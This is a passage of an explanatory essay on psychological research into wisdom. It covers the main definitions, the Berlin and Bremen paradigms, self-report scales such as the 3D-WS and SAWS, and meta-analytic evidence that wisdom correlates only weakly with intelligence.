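# Wisdom, intelligence and good judgment: what psychological research implies for AI

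## What do psychologists mean by wisdom, and how do they measure it?

Psychologists use "wisdom" to mean sound reasoning about hard human problems that have no single correct answer, such as whether to leave a marriage, how to settle a quarrel between two brothers over a farm, or what to tell a friend who has just lost her job. Most researchers add that a wise person considers other people's good as well as their own. In the encyclopedia entry *Wisdom*, Grossmann (2024) describes wisdom as sound judgment in complex situations and distinguishes it from accumulated knowledge.

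Philosophers have argued about wisdom since antiquity, but psychologists took it up late. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, counted fewer than ten journal articles per decade with the keyword "wisdom" before the 1980s, and 720 from 2010 onward. The first formal definition that came with a test appeared in 1990. Psychologists were drawn to the subject partly because they suspected that IQ tests miss something people need to live well. The same suspicion now extends to machines, and Grossmann lists the wisdom of artificial agents among the field's newer questions.

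Psychologists have measured intelligence for much longer than wisdom, and they commonly distinguish two kinds. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. A typical test shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test taker works out which shape completes the pattern. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and verbal skill, and psychologists usually measure it with a vocabulary test.

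Researchers measure how closely two such qualities go together with a correlation, written *r*, which runs from -1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and a negative value means people who score high on one tend to score low on the other. Most correlations in wisdom research are small. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and *r* is .30, about 60 of every 100 people in the top half on one measure will also be in the top half on the other, compared with 50 by chance. At .70, about 75 will. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common, which is 9 percent at .30.

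### The main conceptions

Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, the "Berlin group", ran the first large research program on wisdom. They treated it as a kind of expertise in "the fundamental pragmatics of life", meaning expert knowledge of how human lives go and how to conduct one. Dong and colleagues explain that life, unlike other fields of expertise, mostly presents problems without clear right answers. The Berlin group therefore added qualities that an expert in chess, for example, can do without: attention to context, tolerance of other people's values, and an ability to cope with uncertainty.

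Robert Sternberg, a psychologist also known for his work on intelligence, focused less on the thinker than on the solution. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) summarizes his balance theory, in which a wise solution balances one's own interests against those of other people and the wider setting, with the aim of a common good. It also weighs short-term against long-term consequences, and balances adapting to a situation, changing it and leaving it. For example, a nurse who disagrees with her hospital over a new rota could accept it, campaign against it or find another job. By Sternberg's account, a wise nurse would consider how each option would affect her patients, her family and herself, both next month and in five years.

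The sociologist Monika Ardelt criticized the Berlin group for a different reason. They had studied wisdom as a kind of knowledge, but she held that it is a quality of persons. Someone may know a great deal about grief and still be no help to a grieving friend. Ardelt therefore defined wisdom as a combination of three personality dimensions. The cognitive dimension is a desire to understand life, especially people's inner lives and relationships. The reflective dimension is a readiness to look at events from many sides, and so to notice one's own blind spots. The compassionate dimension is sympathetic love for others. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) also mention a more practical motive for this definition in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*. It lends itself to a questionnaire, whereas the Berlin interviews are cumbersome to analyze.

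Other researchers after her also treated wisdom as a matter of personality. Michael Levenson, Carolyn Aldwin and their colleagues see its core as self-transcendence, a loosening of the boundary between oneself and others that makes a person's sense of who they are depend less on status or possessions. Jeffrey Webster defined wisdom as the will and ability to use the lessons of critical life experiences to help oneself and others develop.

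Igor Grossmann studies wise reasoning, a set of habits of thought that people bring to social conflicts. These habits are admitting the limits of one's knowledge, taking several perspectives, expecting change and seeking compromise. Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality*, illustrate them with a letter to an American advice columnist. A woman writes that around election time her husband becomes absorbed in politics and shows his favorite news clips to visiting friends, who are too polite to object. She has asked him to stop, but he refuses. Grossmann and Brienza suggest that a wise reasoner in her position would start by admitting that she doesn't know why the clips matter so much to him. She would also notice that the behavior may pass, consider how the friends see it, and look for an arrangement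 that gives everybody something. A clever but self-centered reasoner might win the argument by listing every evening the husband has spoiled, but damage the marriage in doing so.

The example is weak evidence, because Grossmann and Brienza compare a wise person with a *self-focused* intelligent one, and they concede that an intelligent person could well take the wise path. But it does illustrate the distinction they want to draw. Formal logic and specialist knowledge help most when all the relevant quantities are known, as in an engineering problem. In the case of the letter, almost everything is uncertain, including what would count as a good outcome.

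### The common model and its critics

By the end of the 2010s, there were almost as many definitions of wisdom as teams studying it. In July 2019, a group of researchers met in Toronto to seek agreement, guided by a survey of their colleagues. Grossmann, Weststrate and Ardelt (2020) reported the result, known as the common wisdom model, in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*. They wrote that the various approaches converge on the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. The kind they meant, perspectival metacognition, includes intellectual humility (recognizing that one's knowledge is limited and that one may be wrong), considering and balancing different viewpoints, and adapting one's approach to the context. The moral grounding consists of aspirations to balance one's own interests with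 those of others, to pursue the truth, and to recognize a humanity shared with people outside one's own group.

The journal printed nine critical commentaries alongside the article. Few of the critics disputed that perspective-taking and humility are part of wisdom. They mostly thought Grossmann and his co-authors had left something out or left it vague.

In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life* (2020), Judith Glück, a psychologist at the University of Klagenfurt, accepts the core of the common model but offers herself as a counterexample. She says she is practiced at considering perspectives and knowing the limits of her knowledge, and can answer a difficult life problem in a way that raters would probably score as wise. But in family conflicts and endless meetings, she sometimes yells and slams doors. She concludes that the common model describes wise *reasoning*,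 and that wise *behavior* takes something more, chiefly the ability to handle strong feelings. In an earlier survey she cites, 30 experts rated 47 characteristics for their importance to wisdom on a scale from 1 to 9. Recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge scored highest, at 8.8, but empathy scored 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0, and neither is a named part of the common model. Glück suspects they are missing because the model was built by consensus, which leaves out whatever only some schools have studied.

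Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) replied in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom*. They argued, according to Kristjánsson and colleagues, that perspectival metacognition already includes emotion regulation and that empathy is roughly the same as taking another's perspective. Kristjánsson and colleagues disagree, because perspective-taking shows a person how others see a matter but not the fitting way to see it. For example, a furious man may understand his brother's view and stay furious. Kristjánsson and colleagues have a stake in the dispute, since they are developing a rival model based on Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, but their point holds even if one doesn't accept Aristotle's account.

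The moral half of the model drew stronger criticism. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, found the definition of moral aspirations vague and their link to metacognition unclear. They wanted the model to include theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people think and feel. Aldwin, Igarashi and Levenson (2020), in *Only Half the Story*, argued that the common model covers only practical wisdom, while wisdom traditions around the world also recognize *sophia*, a more contemplative kind. The researchers who proposed the model also disagree. Ardelt wants more compassion in it, Justin Brienza doubts that wisdom requires moral grounding even in theory, and Grossmann has conceded that the moral part "remains underspecified".

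A year later, Grossmann (2021) found the same split in *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey*, which asked researchers in psychology, philosophy, education and cognitive science about wisdom and morality. Almost half of the 135 who answered said that a person cannot be wise without being moral, and roughly another quarter saw morality as a precursor of wisdom. Only 43 of 152 respondents knew the common model. Those who did mostly endorsed its metacognitive part, but some thought the moral part needed more elaboration and others thought it did not belong there. The respondents were volunteers answering in English during a pandemic, so the percentages are rough, but the disagreement is clear.

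Whether wisdom includes moral aspiration affects what a test of wisdom should measure. A con man might read his victims' points of view accurately, know exactly what he doesn't know about them, and adjust as circumstances change. A test that covers only the metacognitive part of wisdom might rank him near the top, even though he isn't wise at all if moral aspiration is part of wisdom.

### Performance measures

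Psychologists use two broad kinds of wisdom test. In a performance measure, people respond to a dilemma and raters score the response. In a self-report measure, people rate statements about themselves.

The oldest performance measure is the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm. An interviewer reads out a short, bare description of a life problem, and the participant thinks aloud about what one could consider and do. The best-known problem is "A 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away." In another version, she wants to move out of her family home. Trained raters then judge a transcript of the answer on five criteria. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) used a scale from 1 (very little like an ideal response) to 7 (very much like one). Two raters judged each criterion, and the total combined all ten ratings.

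Two made-up answers, with made-up ratings, show how the scoring works. Here is the first:

> A fifteen-year-old is a child. Her parents should forbid it and keep her away from the boy until she forgets him. Nobody that age knows what love is, and marriages like that always end in divorce.

And the second:

> The law probably won't let her marry yet, so there is some time, and I'd start by finding out why it has to be now. She may be in love, or pregnant, or trying to get away from somebody at home. If she's trying to get away, she needs a safe place to stay before anyone talks about weddings. Otherwise I'd ask her what she thinks will be different the day after the wedding, and I'd want to hear from her parents separately. Perhaps an engagement would give her most of what she wants. I wouldn't have wanted to marry that young, but in some families it's ordinary, and they aren't fools. What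 she wants at fifteen may look strange to her at twenty. I've heard only one sentence about this girl, so I could be wrong about all of it, and I'd favor whatever is easiest to undo.

| Criterion | What raters look for | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Knowledge of human nature, development and relationships | 2: knows that early marriages are risky, but turns the risk into a law of nature | 6: names several quite different reasons a girl might have |
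| Procedural knowledge | Strategies for handling life problems and giving advice | 2: one strategy, prohibition | 6: an order of steps, with safety first and a fallback |
| Life-span contextualism | Awareness of how age, culture and circumstances shape a problem | 1: her age settles everything | 5: her home, the law, her later self |
| Value relativism | Acceptance that people and societies hold different values | 1: allows for no other view | 5: sets out a personal preference and makes room for others |
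| Recognition and management of uncertainty | Awareness of what one cannot know, and ways to act anyway | 1: "nobody", "always" | 6: admits how little is known and prefers reversible steps |

The first answer received an average rating of 1.4 and the second 5.6. Raters give no credit for opposing or supporting the wedding. The first speaker could have disapproved just as strongly and scored much higher by considering why the girl wanted to marry so soon.

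People's answers tend to score toward the bottom of the scale. Glück and colleagues advertised in newspapers and on the radio in the Austrian province of Carinthia for people whom others considered wise, and 47 nominees agreed to take part. They responded to a different Berlin problem, about a person who looks back and realizes that they have not achieved what they once wanted. The nominees averaged 3.17 out of 7, compared with 2.62 for a group of the same age and sex. The nominees scored higher, as one would hope, but the difference shrank to borderline statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the nominees' better education and vocabulary.

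Scoring depends on human judgment, and raters do not always agree. In the Carinthian study, correlations between the two raters ranged from .47 for contextualism to .72 for procedural knowledge. Agreement was higher in earlier studies, and Glück and colleagues wonder whether their student raters were less suited to the work than middle-aged academics would have been. The method is also slow and expensive. Each participant attended two interview sessions of about an hour and a half and received €70, and the interviews then had to be transcribed. To save money, some researchers now collect written answers and have untrained readers give each a single overall rating based on their own idea of wisdom. Dong and colleagues report moderate to large correlations between these ratings and those of trained raters, which suggests that the five criteria are at least close to what ordinary people recognize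 as wise.

The Berlin problems concern strangers. Ursula Staudinger, who had worked with Baltes, thought that insight into life in general might differ from insight into one's own, and her group designed the Bremen Wisdom Paradigm for the latter. Participants think aloud about themselves as a friend: how they typically behave, how they act in difficult situations and why, what their strengths and weaknesses are, what they would like to change. Trained raters again apply five criteria, which run parallel to the Berlin ones:

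- rich self-knowledge;
- heuristics of growth and self-regulation, such as ways of managing one's feelings and keeping up close relationships;
- interrelating the self, or seeing how one's conduct depends on other people and on circumstances;
- self-relativism, the ability to appraise oneself critically while tolerating others' values;
- tolerance of ambiguity, which here means handling the uncertainties of one's own life.

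Grossmann's wise-reasoning measure supplies much more detail than the single sentence about the 15-year-old. Participants read a newspaper article about a conflict in society, or a letter to an advice column about a personal one, and then describe how they think the conflict will unfold and why. Trained coders score the answer on six dimensions. Applied to the letter about the husband and his news clips, they would work roughly like this:

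- *others' perspectives*: does the participant consider how the husband and the guests see the evening?
- *change*: does the participant allow that his enthusiasm may fade after the election?
- *flexibility*: does the participant foresee several possible outcomes, or only one?
- *uncertainty*: does the participant admit to not knowing enough about the couple?
- *compromise*: does the participant predict or value a deal, such as clips before dinner and none after?
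- *resolution*: does the participant predict or value an eventual end to the quarrel?

The last two criteria are somewhat questionable, because a participant who predicts that two entrenched sides will never settle may be right and still earn less credit than one who expects them to make peace.

### Self-report scales

Questionnaires are far cheaper. Participants rate a list of statements. The researcher reverses the scores on statements that express the opposite of wisdom, then adds up or averages all the scores. Glück and colleagues compared the three most popular scales.

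| Scale | What it covers | Sample statements | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale (3D-WS), by Ardelt | Cognitive, reflective and compassionate dimensions | "I always try to look at all sides of a problem"; reversed: "You can classify almost all people as either honest or crooked" | 39 statements, 5-point ratings |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (SAWS), by Webster | Critical life experience, emotional regulation, reminiscence, humor, openness | "I have overcome many painful events in my life"; "I can chuckle at personal embarrassments" | 40 statements, 6-point ratings |
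| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory (ASTI), by Levenson and colleagues | Inner peace, a sense of unity with others and with nature | "My peace of mind is not easily upset" | 35 statements, 4-point ratings; Glück and colleagues scored only the 25 on self-transcendence |

A person who agreed strongly with every SAWS statement would have had a hard life, thought about it a good deal and learned to find humor in it, but may not be wise. Scholars in the 2021 survey chose humor and factual knowledge least often when picking the characteristics central to their own definitions of wisdom. Yet humor accounts for a fifth of the SAWS statements, and factual knowledge accounts for a fifth of the marks given by the Berlin raters.

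A newer questionnaire, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS), ties its statements to one real event. Participants first recall a difficult conflict with a close friend and write down when it happened and what they thought and felt. They then rate 21 statements about what they did at the time, such as "Put myself in the other person's shoes". The statements cover five dimensions: the other person's perspective, change, intellectual humility, the search for compromise or resolution, and an outsider's view. In their review of the field, *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate consider such methods an advance over scales that ask people what they are like in general.

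### Best effort and typical conduct

A performance measure captures something close to a person's best effort, because the participant sits in a quiet room with an interviewer, has nothing at stake in the 15-year-old's future, and knows that somebody will evaluate the answer. A self-report scale captures people's own impressions of how they typically reason. To rate "I always try to look at all sides of a problem", they have to sum up a great many ordinary days. Dong and colleagues give this difference between maximal and typical performance as one of their main explanations of why the two kinds of measure correlate with different variables.

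The two can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Glück says she would do well on a dilemma but would also have slammed doors to report. Ardelt has long made the same criticism of the Berlin method, arguing that an intelligent person may talk wisely about a fictitious problem and act foolishly in a similar one at home. Measuring the typical level has a different weakness. Glück and Weststrate observe that the situations that most demand wisdom, such as a divorce or a parent's cancer diagnosis, are rare, so an honest summary of one's usual conduct may have little to do with them.

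Participants in Berlin studies make their best effort at what they consider a good answer, but they do not know that they are taking a wisdom test or what the criteria are. In one earlier experiment, Glück and Baltes told people outright to give a wise response, and some of them did worse.

Self-report is especially problematic for measuring wisdom because nearly every definition of wisdom includes knowing one's own limits. A wise person who reads "I am good at identifying subtle emotions within myself" may remember several times they got it wrong and choose a modest rating, while a less reflective person remembers none and chooses the highest. If this happens often enough, the scale will rank less wise people above wiser ones. Extraversion questionnaires don't have this problem, because being extraverted doesn't make people underrate their extraversion.

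Some evidence suggests that flattering self-images influence the scores. Glück and colleagues cite a study in which the SAWS correlated at .26 with a measure of positive self-deception, and the 3D-WS at .20. Ardelt had tried to guard against this by wording many of her statements in reverse, but disagreement with a reversed statement can be ambiguous. A person may reject "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own" out of a sense of responsibility, or because they believe that nothing ever goes wrong for them.

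The Carinthian nominees, however, scored above the comparison group on all three questionnaires, with averages of 4.62 against 4.27 on the SAWS, for example, and the gap remained when the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary. If wise people consistently underrated themselves, the nominees should have scored lower, so the result is evidence against the idea that the scales simply measure wisdom in reverse. That evidence is a little weaker because some nominators hardly knew their nominees, and people who seem self-assured may be more likely both to be nominated and to rate themselves highly.

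### How far the measures agree

If all these instruments measure one quality, a person who does well on one should do well on the others. Two good thermometers in the same room ought to show nearly the same temperature. Glück and colleagues gave the three scales to the nominees and to 123 other people, and had Berlin answers rated for the nominees and 47 of the others. These are the correlations they obtained:

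| | SAWS | ASTI | Berlin paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3D-WS** | .26 | .58 | .25 |
| **SAWS** | | .50 | .23 |
| **ASTI** | | | .30 |

Four of the six correlations lie between .23 and .30. Only the ASTI, which covers a broad mixture of qualities, correlates moderately with the other two questionnaires, and even a correlation of .58 leaves two thirds of the variation unshared. Glück and Weststrate review the wider literature and conclude that correlations between wisdom measures rarely exceed .30.

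Random error explains little of the weak correlation between wisdom measures. Such error always lowers the correlation between two sets of scores, but the questionnaires are fairly consistent internally, and correcting for it would raise the correlation between the 3D-WS and the SAWS only from .26 to about .30. The gap between best effort and typical conduct can't fully explain the weak correlation either, because both of these scales are self-report. Performance measures don't agree much better with each other. Glück and Weststrate cite a correlation of .27 between the Berlin and Bremen paradigms, even though the two come from the same line of research and use parallel criteria.

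Glück and colleagues looked for underlying factors (clusters of sub-scores that rise and fall together) and found three. One largely matched the SAWS, one the 3D-WS and one the Berlin paradigm, and the factors correlated with one another at .11 to .17. The measures also differ in how they relate to concern for others. People who described themselves as more empathic scored higher on all three questionnaires (correlations of .26 to .39), but self-described empathy was unrelated to Berlin scores (-.01). Some of that difference arises because empathy was also measured by self-report. Even so, a researcher who believes that care for others is essential to wisdom has little reason to think that the Berlin criteria measure it.

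Glück and Weststrate nevertheless argue that different conceptions of wisdom describe parts of a single quality. They interviewed participants about a serious conflict and another difficult event from their own lives, and separate raters scored the transcripts by the criteria of four conceptions of wisdom. Participants' scores on Ardelt's 3D-WS questionnaire correlated with their Berlin scores at only .25. But when raters judged the same interview by Ardelt's dimensions and by the Berlin criteria, the two sets of ratings correlated at .72. Ratings by untrained students, who used their own notions of wisdom, correlated above .60 with all four sets. On this view, the low correlation between the questionnaire and the Berlin score reflects different instruments rather than incompatible definitions.

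This agreement makes it hard to maintain that the theorists are talking about unrelated things. But the panels may have agreed because they all read the same transcripts, and a thoughtful, articulate storyteller is likely to impress every panel, whatever criteria it uses. In that case, the agreement would show that people recognize a wise-sounding account, but not that the components of wisdom occur together in the person who gave it. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues note in *Wisdom Reconsidered* that much of the field's work assumes a common underlying trait, and that researchers have left this assumption largely untested.

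What a study finds about wisdom depends heavily on which test it uses, and age is the clearest example. Glück and Weststrate list studies in which wisdom rises with age, falls with age, peaks in middle life, dips in middle life, or is unrelated to age. Within the Carinthian sample alone, older people scored slightly higher on the SAWS (*r* = .15, just short of statistical significance) and slightly lower on the 3D-WS (*r* = -.17). The two scales' correlations with fluid intelligence also had opposite signs.

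## How closely does wisdom track intelligence, and is intelligence needed for it?

Wisdom researchers expect intelligence to help people become wise, but only somewhat. Someone who takes in information quickly and learns easily from experience should have more to draw on when a friend asks for advice. It is less obvious why skill at completing patterns of shapes should make anyone more compassionate or more willing to compromise. Dong and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate, and predicted a small positive correlation between wisdom and intelligence. They expected the correlation to be stronger for performance measures of wisdom than for self-report scales, since a Berlin interview and an intelligence test both require a person's best effort.

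### The size of the correlation

Dong and colleagues searched a database of psychological research in 2017 and again in 2021, checked the reference lists of the articles they found, and asked other researchers for unpublished results. For intelligence, they found 16 articles and unpublished projects, with 56 correlations from 17 samples of participants. The correlations outnumber the samples because researchers often give the same people several tests, and the statistical model accounted for that overlap.

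The average correlation was .115. The table below breaks it down by the tests used. The confidence interval is a range of values for the true average that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes zero, the data are compatible with no relationship. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people also has the higher wisdom score.

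| Tests | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Chance that the more intelligent person scores as wiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All measures** | .115 | .061 to .170 | 54% |
| **Performance measures** | .148 | .091 to .205 | 55% |
| Berlin paradigm | .224 | .168 to .280 | 57% |
| Bremen paradigm | .078 | -.032 to .187 | 52% |
| Grossmann's wise-reasoning measure | .046 | -.014 to .107 | 51% |
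| **Self-report measures** | .034 | -.046 to .113 | 51% |
| SAWS | .088 | -.013 to .188 | 53% |
| 3D-WS | .083 | -.019 to .185 | 53% |
| ASTI | -.013 | -.124 to .099 | 50% |
| SWIS | -.100 | -.255 to .055 | 47% |
| **Crystallized intelligence tests** | .213 | .150 to .276 | 57% |
| **Fluid intelligence tests** | .065 | .003 to .127 | 52% |
| **Tests that mix the two** | .031 | -.065 to .128 | 51% |

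Both predictions held. Performance measures correlate more strongly with intelligence than questionnaires do, and the difference is statistically significant (*p* = .009). But the average for performance measures depends heavily on the Berlin paradigm, the only performance measure whose interval excludes zero. The Bremen paradigm and Grossmann's measure have correlations similar to those of the questionnaires. Researchers will therefore usually find that intelligent people are a little wiser if they use the Berlin problems, but may well find no relationship if they use Grossmann's letters and newspaper articles.

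Journals' preference for positive findings probably didn't inflate this meta-analysis. About 41 percent of its 56 correlations came from unpublished work, and the published and unpublished correlations both averaged .115. Correlations also weren't systematically larger in small studies than in large ones.

The individual correlations vary more than chance would explain. Dong and colleagues attribute 23 percent of the variation to sampling error, half to differences within studies among tests given to the same people, and 27 percent to differences between studies. Sorting the results by wisdom measure reduced the variation beyond chance but didn't remove it. The figure of .115 is therefore an average over several different relationships. Most of the participants behind it lived in Europe and North America.

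A second meta-analysis, Darboh's *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning* (2023), found similar results. It reviewed 22 published studies of wisdom and mental abilities. The pooled effects, converted to correlations, were about .18 for crystallized intelligence (from 14 studies) and .13 for fluid intelligence (from 10). Tests of general intellectual functioning, attention and executive function showed no significant relationship with wisdom. The two reviews share many of their studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

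Unlike the larger meta-analysis, Darboh found no significant difference in how closely intelligence correlates with tests of insight into life in general, which are mostly performance measures, and tests of insight into oneself, which are mostly questionnaires. The averages for crystallized intelligence did differ in the same direction as in the larger meta-analysis. Darboh's comparison included so few studies of self-insight that it could easily have missed a real difference.

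### What a correlation of .15 means

The correlation for performance measures is .148. Squaring it gives .022, so wisdom and intelligence scores have about 2 percent of their variation in common. Shared variation is hard to translate into everyday terms, even though 2 percent sounds like almost nothing.

The chance in the last column of the table is easier to picture. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, it equals

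1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula gives the probability that the difference between two people in intelligence and the difference between them in wisdom point the same way. For *r* = .148 the arcsine is .1485, dividing by π gives .047, and the chance is .547. Suppose a family wants one of two aunts to settle the brothers' quarrel over the farm, and picks the more intelligent one. Over many such families, this would select the wiser aunt about 55 times in 100. A coin toss would do so 50 times.

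The same correlation can be used to predict a person's wisdom score from their intelligence score. Someone with an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above average, ahead of about 84 percent of people. The best prediction for that person's wisdom is .148 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 56 percent. The most intelligent of 100 random people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, which predicts wisdom .37 standard deviations above the mean, ahead of about 64 percent. These predictions are very loose, because people with the same IQ differ in wisdom almost as much as people in general do (the standard deviation is 99 percent as large).

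Even so, the correlation is positive. Dong and colleagues use conventions from personality and social psychology that treat .10 as a small effect, .20 as medium and .30 as large, which makes the Berlin figure medium. Nothing in the meta-analysis supports the popular idea that intelligence comes at the expense of wisdom. The SWIS has a negative average correlation, but its interval extends well above zero. Because intelligence and wisdom are nearly independent, some brilliant people are foolish and others are wise, and some wise people are not very intelligent.

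Wisdom tests correlate only weakly with one another. In the Carinthian study, Berlin scores correlated with the three wisdom questionnaires at .23 to .30, while in the meta-analysis they correlate with intelligence at .224. The Berlin paradigm is therefore almost as closely tied to intelligence tests as to other wisdom tests. If wisdom tests correlated strongly with one another and weakly with intelligence tests, one could conclude with some confidence that they measure a separate quality. At present they correlate weakly with both, so the overall correlation of .115 between "wisdom" and intelligence averages results from tests that may not measure the same quality.

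### Vocabulary, knowledge and the Berlin paradigm

Crystallized intelligence correlates with wisdom more than three times as strongly as fluid intelligence does. The Carinthian nominees, for example, had better vocabularies than the comparison group but were no better at inductive reasoning, which involves working out a rule from examples.

One explanation, which Dong and colleagues take from Glück, is that fluid and crystallized intelligence contribute to wisdom differently. Fluid intelligence lets a person think about a problem in a complex way. Crystallized intelligence is closer to the knowledge that builds up after years of thinking about life in this way. For example, a 60-year-old who has seen several marriages fail for different reasons doesn't need much reasoning power to think of another reason one might fail.

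A less interesting explanation is that the tests overlap in content. Two of the five Berlin criteria reward knowledge. Besides vocabulary tests, the crystallized tests in the meta-analysis include comprehension tests about everyday social matters (a question might ask why people should keep promises to strangers) and a questionnaire on practical knowledge. A person who knows how families and institutions usually work will score higher on both the wisdom and the intelligence tests. Grossmann's measure has no criterion for knowledge, and its correlation with intelligence is close to zero.

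The high correlations for the Berlin paradigm and for crystallized intelligence may also be partly the same finding counted twice. With only 17 samples, Dong and colleagues could sort the correlations by wisdom test or by intelligence test, but not by both at once. If Berlin researchers used vocabulary tests more often than others did, each figure would raise the other. The result for mixed tests may be a sign of a similar overlap. Correlations for tests that combine fluid and crystallized questions should average between .065 and .213, but the average is .031. That could be chance, or researchers may have mostly paired mixed tests with wisdom measures that correlate weakly with both kinds of intelligence.

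For the same reason, the meta-analysis's near-zero average for self-report questionnaires may hide a relationship. *Intelligence and wisdom* (Glück and Scherpf, 2022) reports a study in which 155 adults aged 23 to 90 completed four wisdom measures and tests of both kinds of intelligence. Self-reported wisdom was unrelated to fluid intelligence but moderately related to crystallized intelligence.

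The Berlin group had earlier tried to locate wisdom among the qualities that psychologists already measure. Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997), in *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*, gave people Berlin problems and a large battery of other tests. They sorted these tests into intelligence, personality, and measures that lie between the two, such as creativity, social intelligence and habitual styles of thinking. A category's unique contribution is how much worse the tests predict Berlin scores when that category is left out. The measures between intelligence and personality made a larger unique contribution than either of the other two categories.

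The small separate contribution of intelligence is only part of its total contribution. Creativity and social intelligence themselves depend partly on intelligence, and when a regression includes all three groups of predictors, the separate contribution of each excludes whatever they predict in common. Staudinger and her co-authors did show that an intelligence test and a personality questionnaire together leave out much of what Berlin raters reward.

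Another of the group's studies supports this. In it, 36 clinical psychologists and 54 highly educated women in other occupations thought aloud about two life-planning problems. Standard tests of intelligence and personality together accounted for 14 percent of the variation in their wisdom scores, and personality predicted more than intelligence did. Training and practice in clinical psychology was the strongest predictor. However, psychologists also devised the problems and the criteria, and much of a clinical psychologist's work is talking through other people's life plans.

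### Would better measurement find a closer link?

Random error lowers these correlations, as it does those between wisdom measures. Dong and colleagues pooled the reported correlations without correcting for this error.

The standard correction for measurement error divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Reliability runs from 0 for a score that is all error to 1 for a score with none. If the reliability were .70 for the wisdom tests and .85 for the intelligence tests, the divisor would be .77, and the correlation would rise from .148 to .19.

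A skeptic could argue that .70 is too high a reliability to assume, because the Berlin and Bremen paradigms correlate at only .27. If we use .27 as the reliability of a performance measure, treating everything the two paradigms don't share as error, the corrected correlation rises to .31. This assumption is extreme, since Staudinger's group designed the Bremen paradigm to measure something different from the Berlin one.

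Dong and colleagues report adequate to high consistency across dilemmas for both the Berlin paradigm and Grossmann's measure. For a true correlation of .50 to shrink to .148, the wisdom tests would need a reliability of about .10, and people's scores on one dilemma would then barely predict their scores on the next.

Narrow samples can hide a relationship too. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it predicts much less. Students, and people who volunteer for long interviews about life problems, probably differ less in intelligence than the whole population does. If *u* is the standard deviation of intelligence in the population divided by that in the sample, the corrected correlation is

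*ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population. If the standard deviation is 12 in a typical sample, *u* is 1.25 and .148 becomes .18.

The two corrections can be combined:

| Starting point | Observed | Corrected for reliability | Corrected for range as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All performance measures, wisdom reliability .70 | .148 | .19 | .24 |
| All performance measures, wisdom reliability .27 | .148 | .31 | .38 |
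| Berlin paradigm alone, wisdom reliability .70 | .224 | .29 | .35 |

The reliabilities and the spread of IQ are assumptions chosen to show how much the corrections could matter. Even the highest corrected correlation, .38, would leave about 86 percent of the variation in wisdom unexplained by intelligence. At that correlation, the more intelligent of the two aunts would be the wiser one in 62 cases out of 100. So imperfect measurement may well have made a modest relationship look tiny, but it is unlikely to have hidden a strong one.

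The correction for range could also be too large or too small. Many wisdom studies recruit adults of all ages. Older people do worse on tests of fluid intelligence, but their average wisdom scores hardly differ from younger people's. In a sample aged 20 to 80, fluid intelligence therefore varies widely, mostly because of age, and this would weaken its correlation with wisdom in a way the formula doesn't address. The formula also assumes a linear relationship, which many wisdom researchers doubt.

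Verbal skill could instead make the observed correlation too high. A fluent person who talks for ten minutes in a Berlin interview will mention more considerations than an equally thoughtful person who stops after two minutes, and fluent people tend to do well on vocabulary tests. If, for illustration, the length of an answer correlated at .50 with its Berlin rating and at .20 with intelligence, the correlation between rating and intelligence would fall from .224 to about .15 among answers of equal length.

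The other performance measures suggest that talkativeness isn't the main explanation. Participants in the Bremen paradigm also think aloud, and Grossmann's participants answer in their own words. If raters were rewarding fluency, those two tests should correlate with intelligence about as strongly as the Berlin paradigm does, but their correlations are weaker. Length may still help more in a Berlin interview, where raters look for rich knowledge, than in Grossmann's measure, where one sentence may be enough to show that a participant has considered the guests' point of view.

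It is also unclear whether researchers should remove all of the effect of verbal skill, because finding the right words for a grieving friend is part of giving good advice. Someone who understands life well but can't explain it may be wise, though measures that rely on spoken or written answers won't detect that wisdom.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Many researchers believe that a correlation is the wrong way to study how wisdom relates to intelligence. They think a person needs a certain amount of intelligence to think wisely but can have a great deal of it and still be unwise.

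If intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for wisdom, the two have what Glück and Scherpf call a "triangular" relationship, after its shape on a graph. With intelligence on the horizontal axis, wisdom on the vertical axis and a dot for each person, the upper left corner would be empty because nobody would have low intelligence and high wisdom. The lower right corner would be full of intelligent people who aren't wise. An ordinary correlation measures how closely the dots fit a single straight line, so it doesn't show this difference between the corners.

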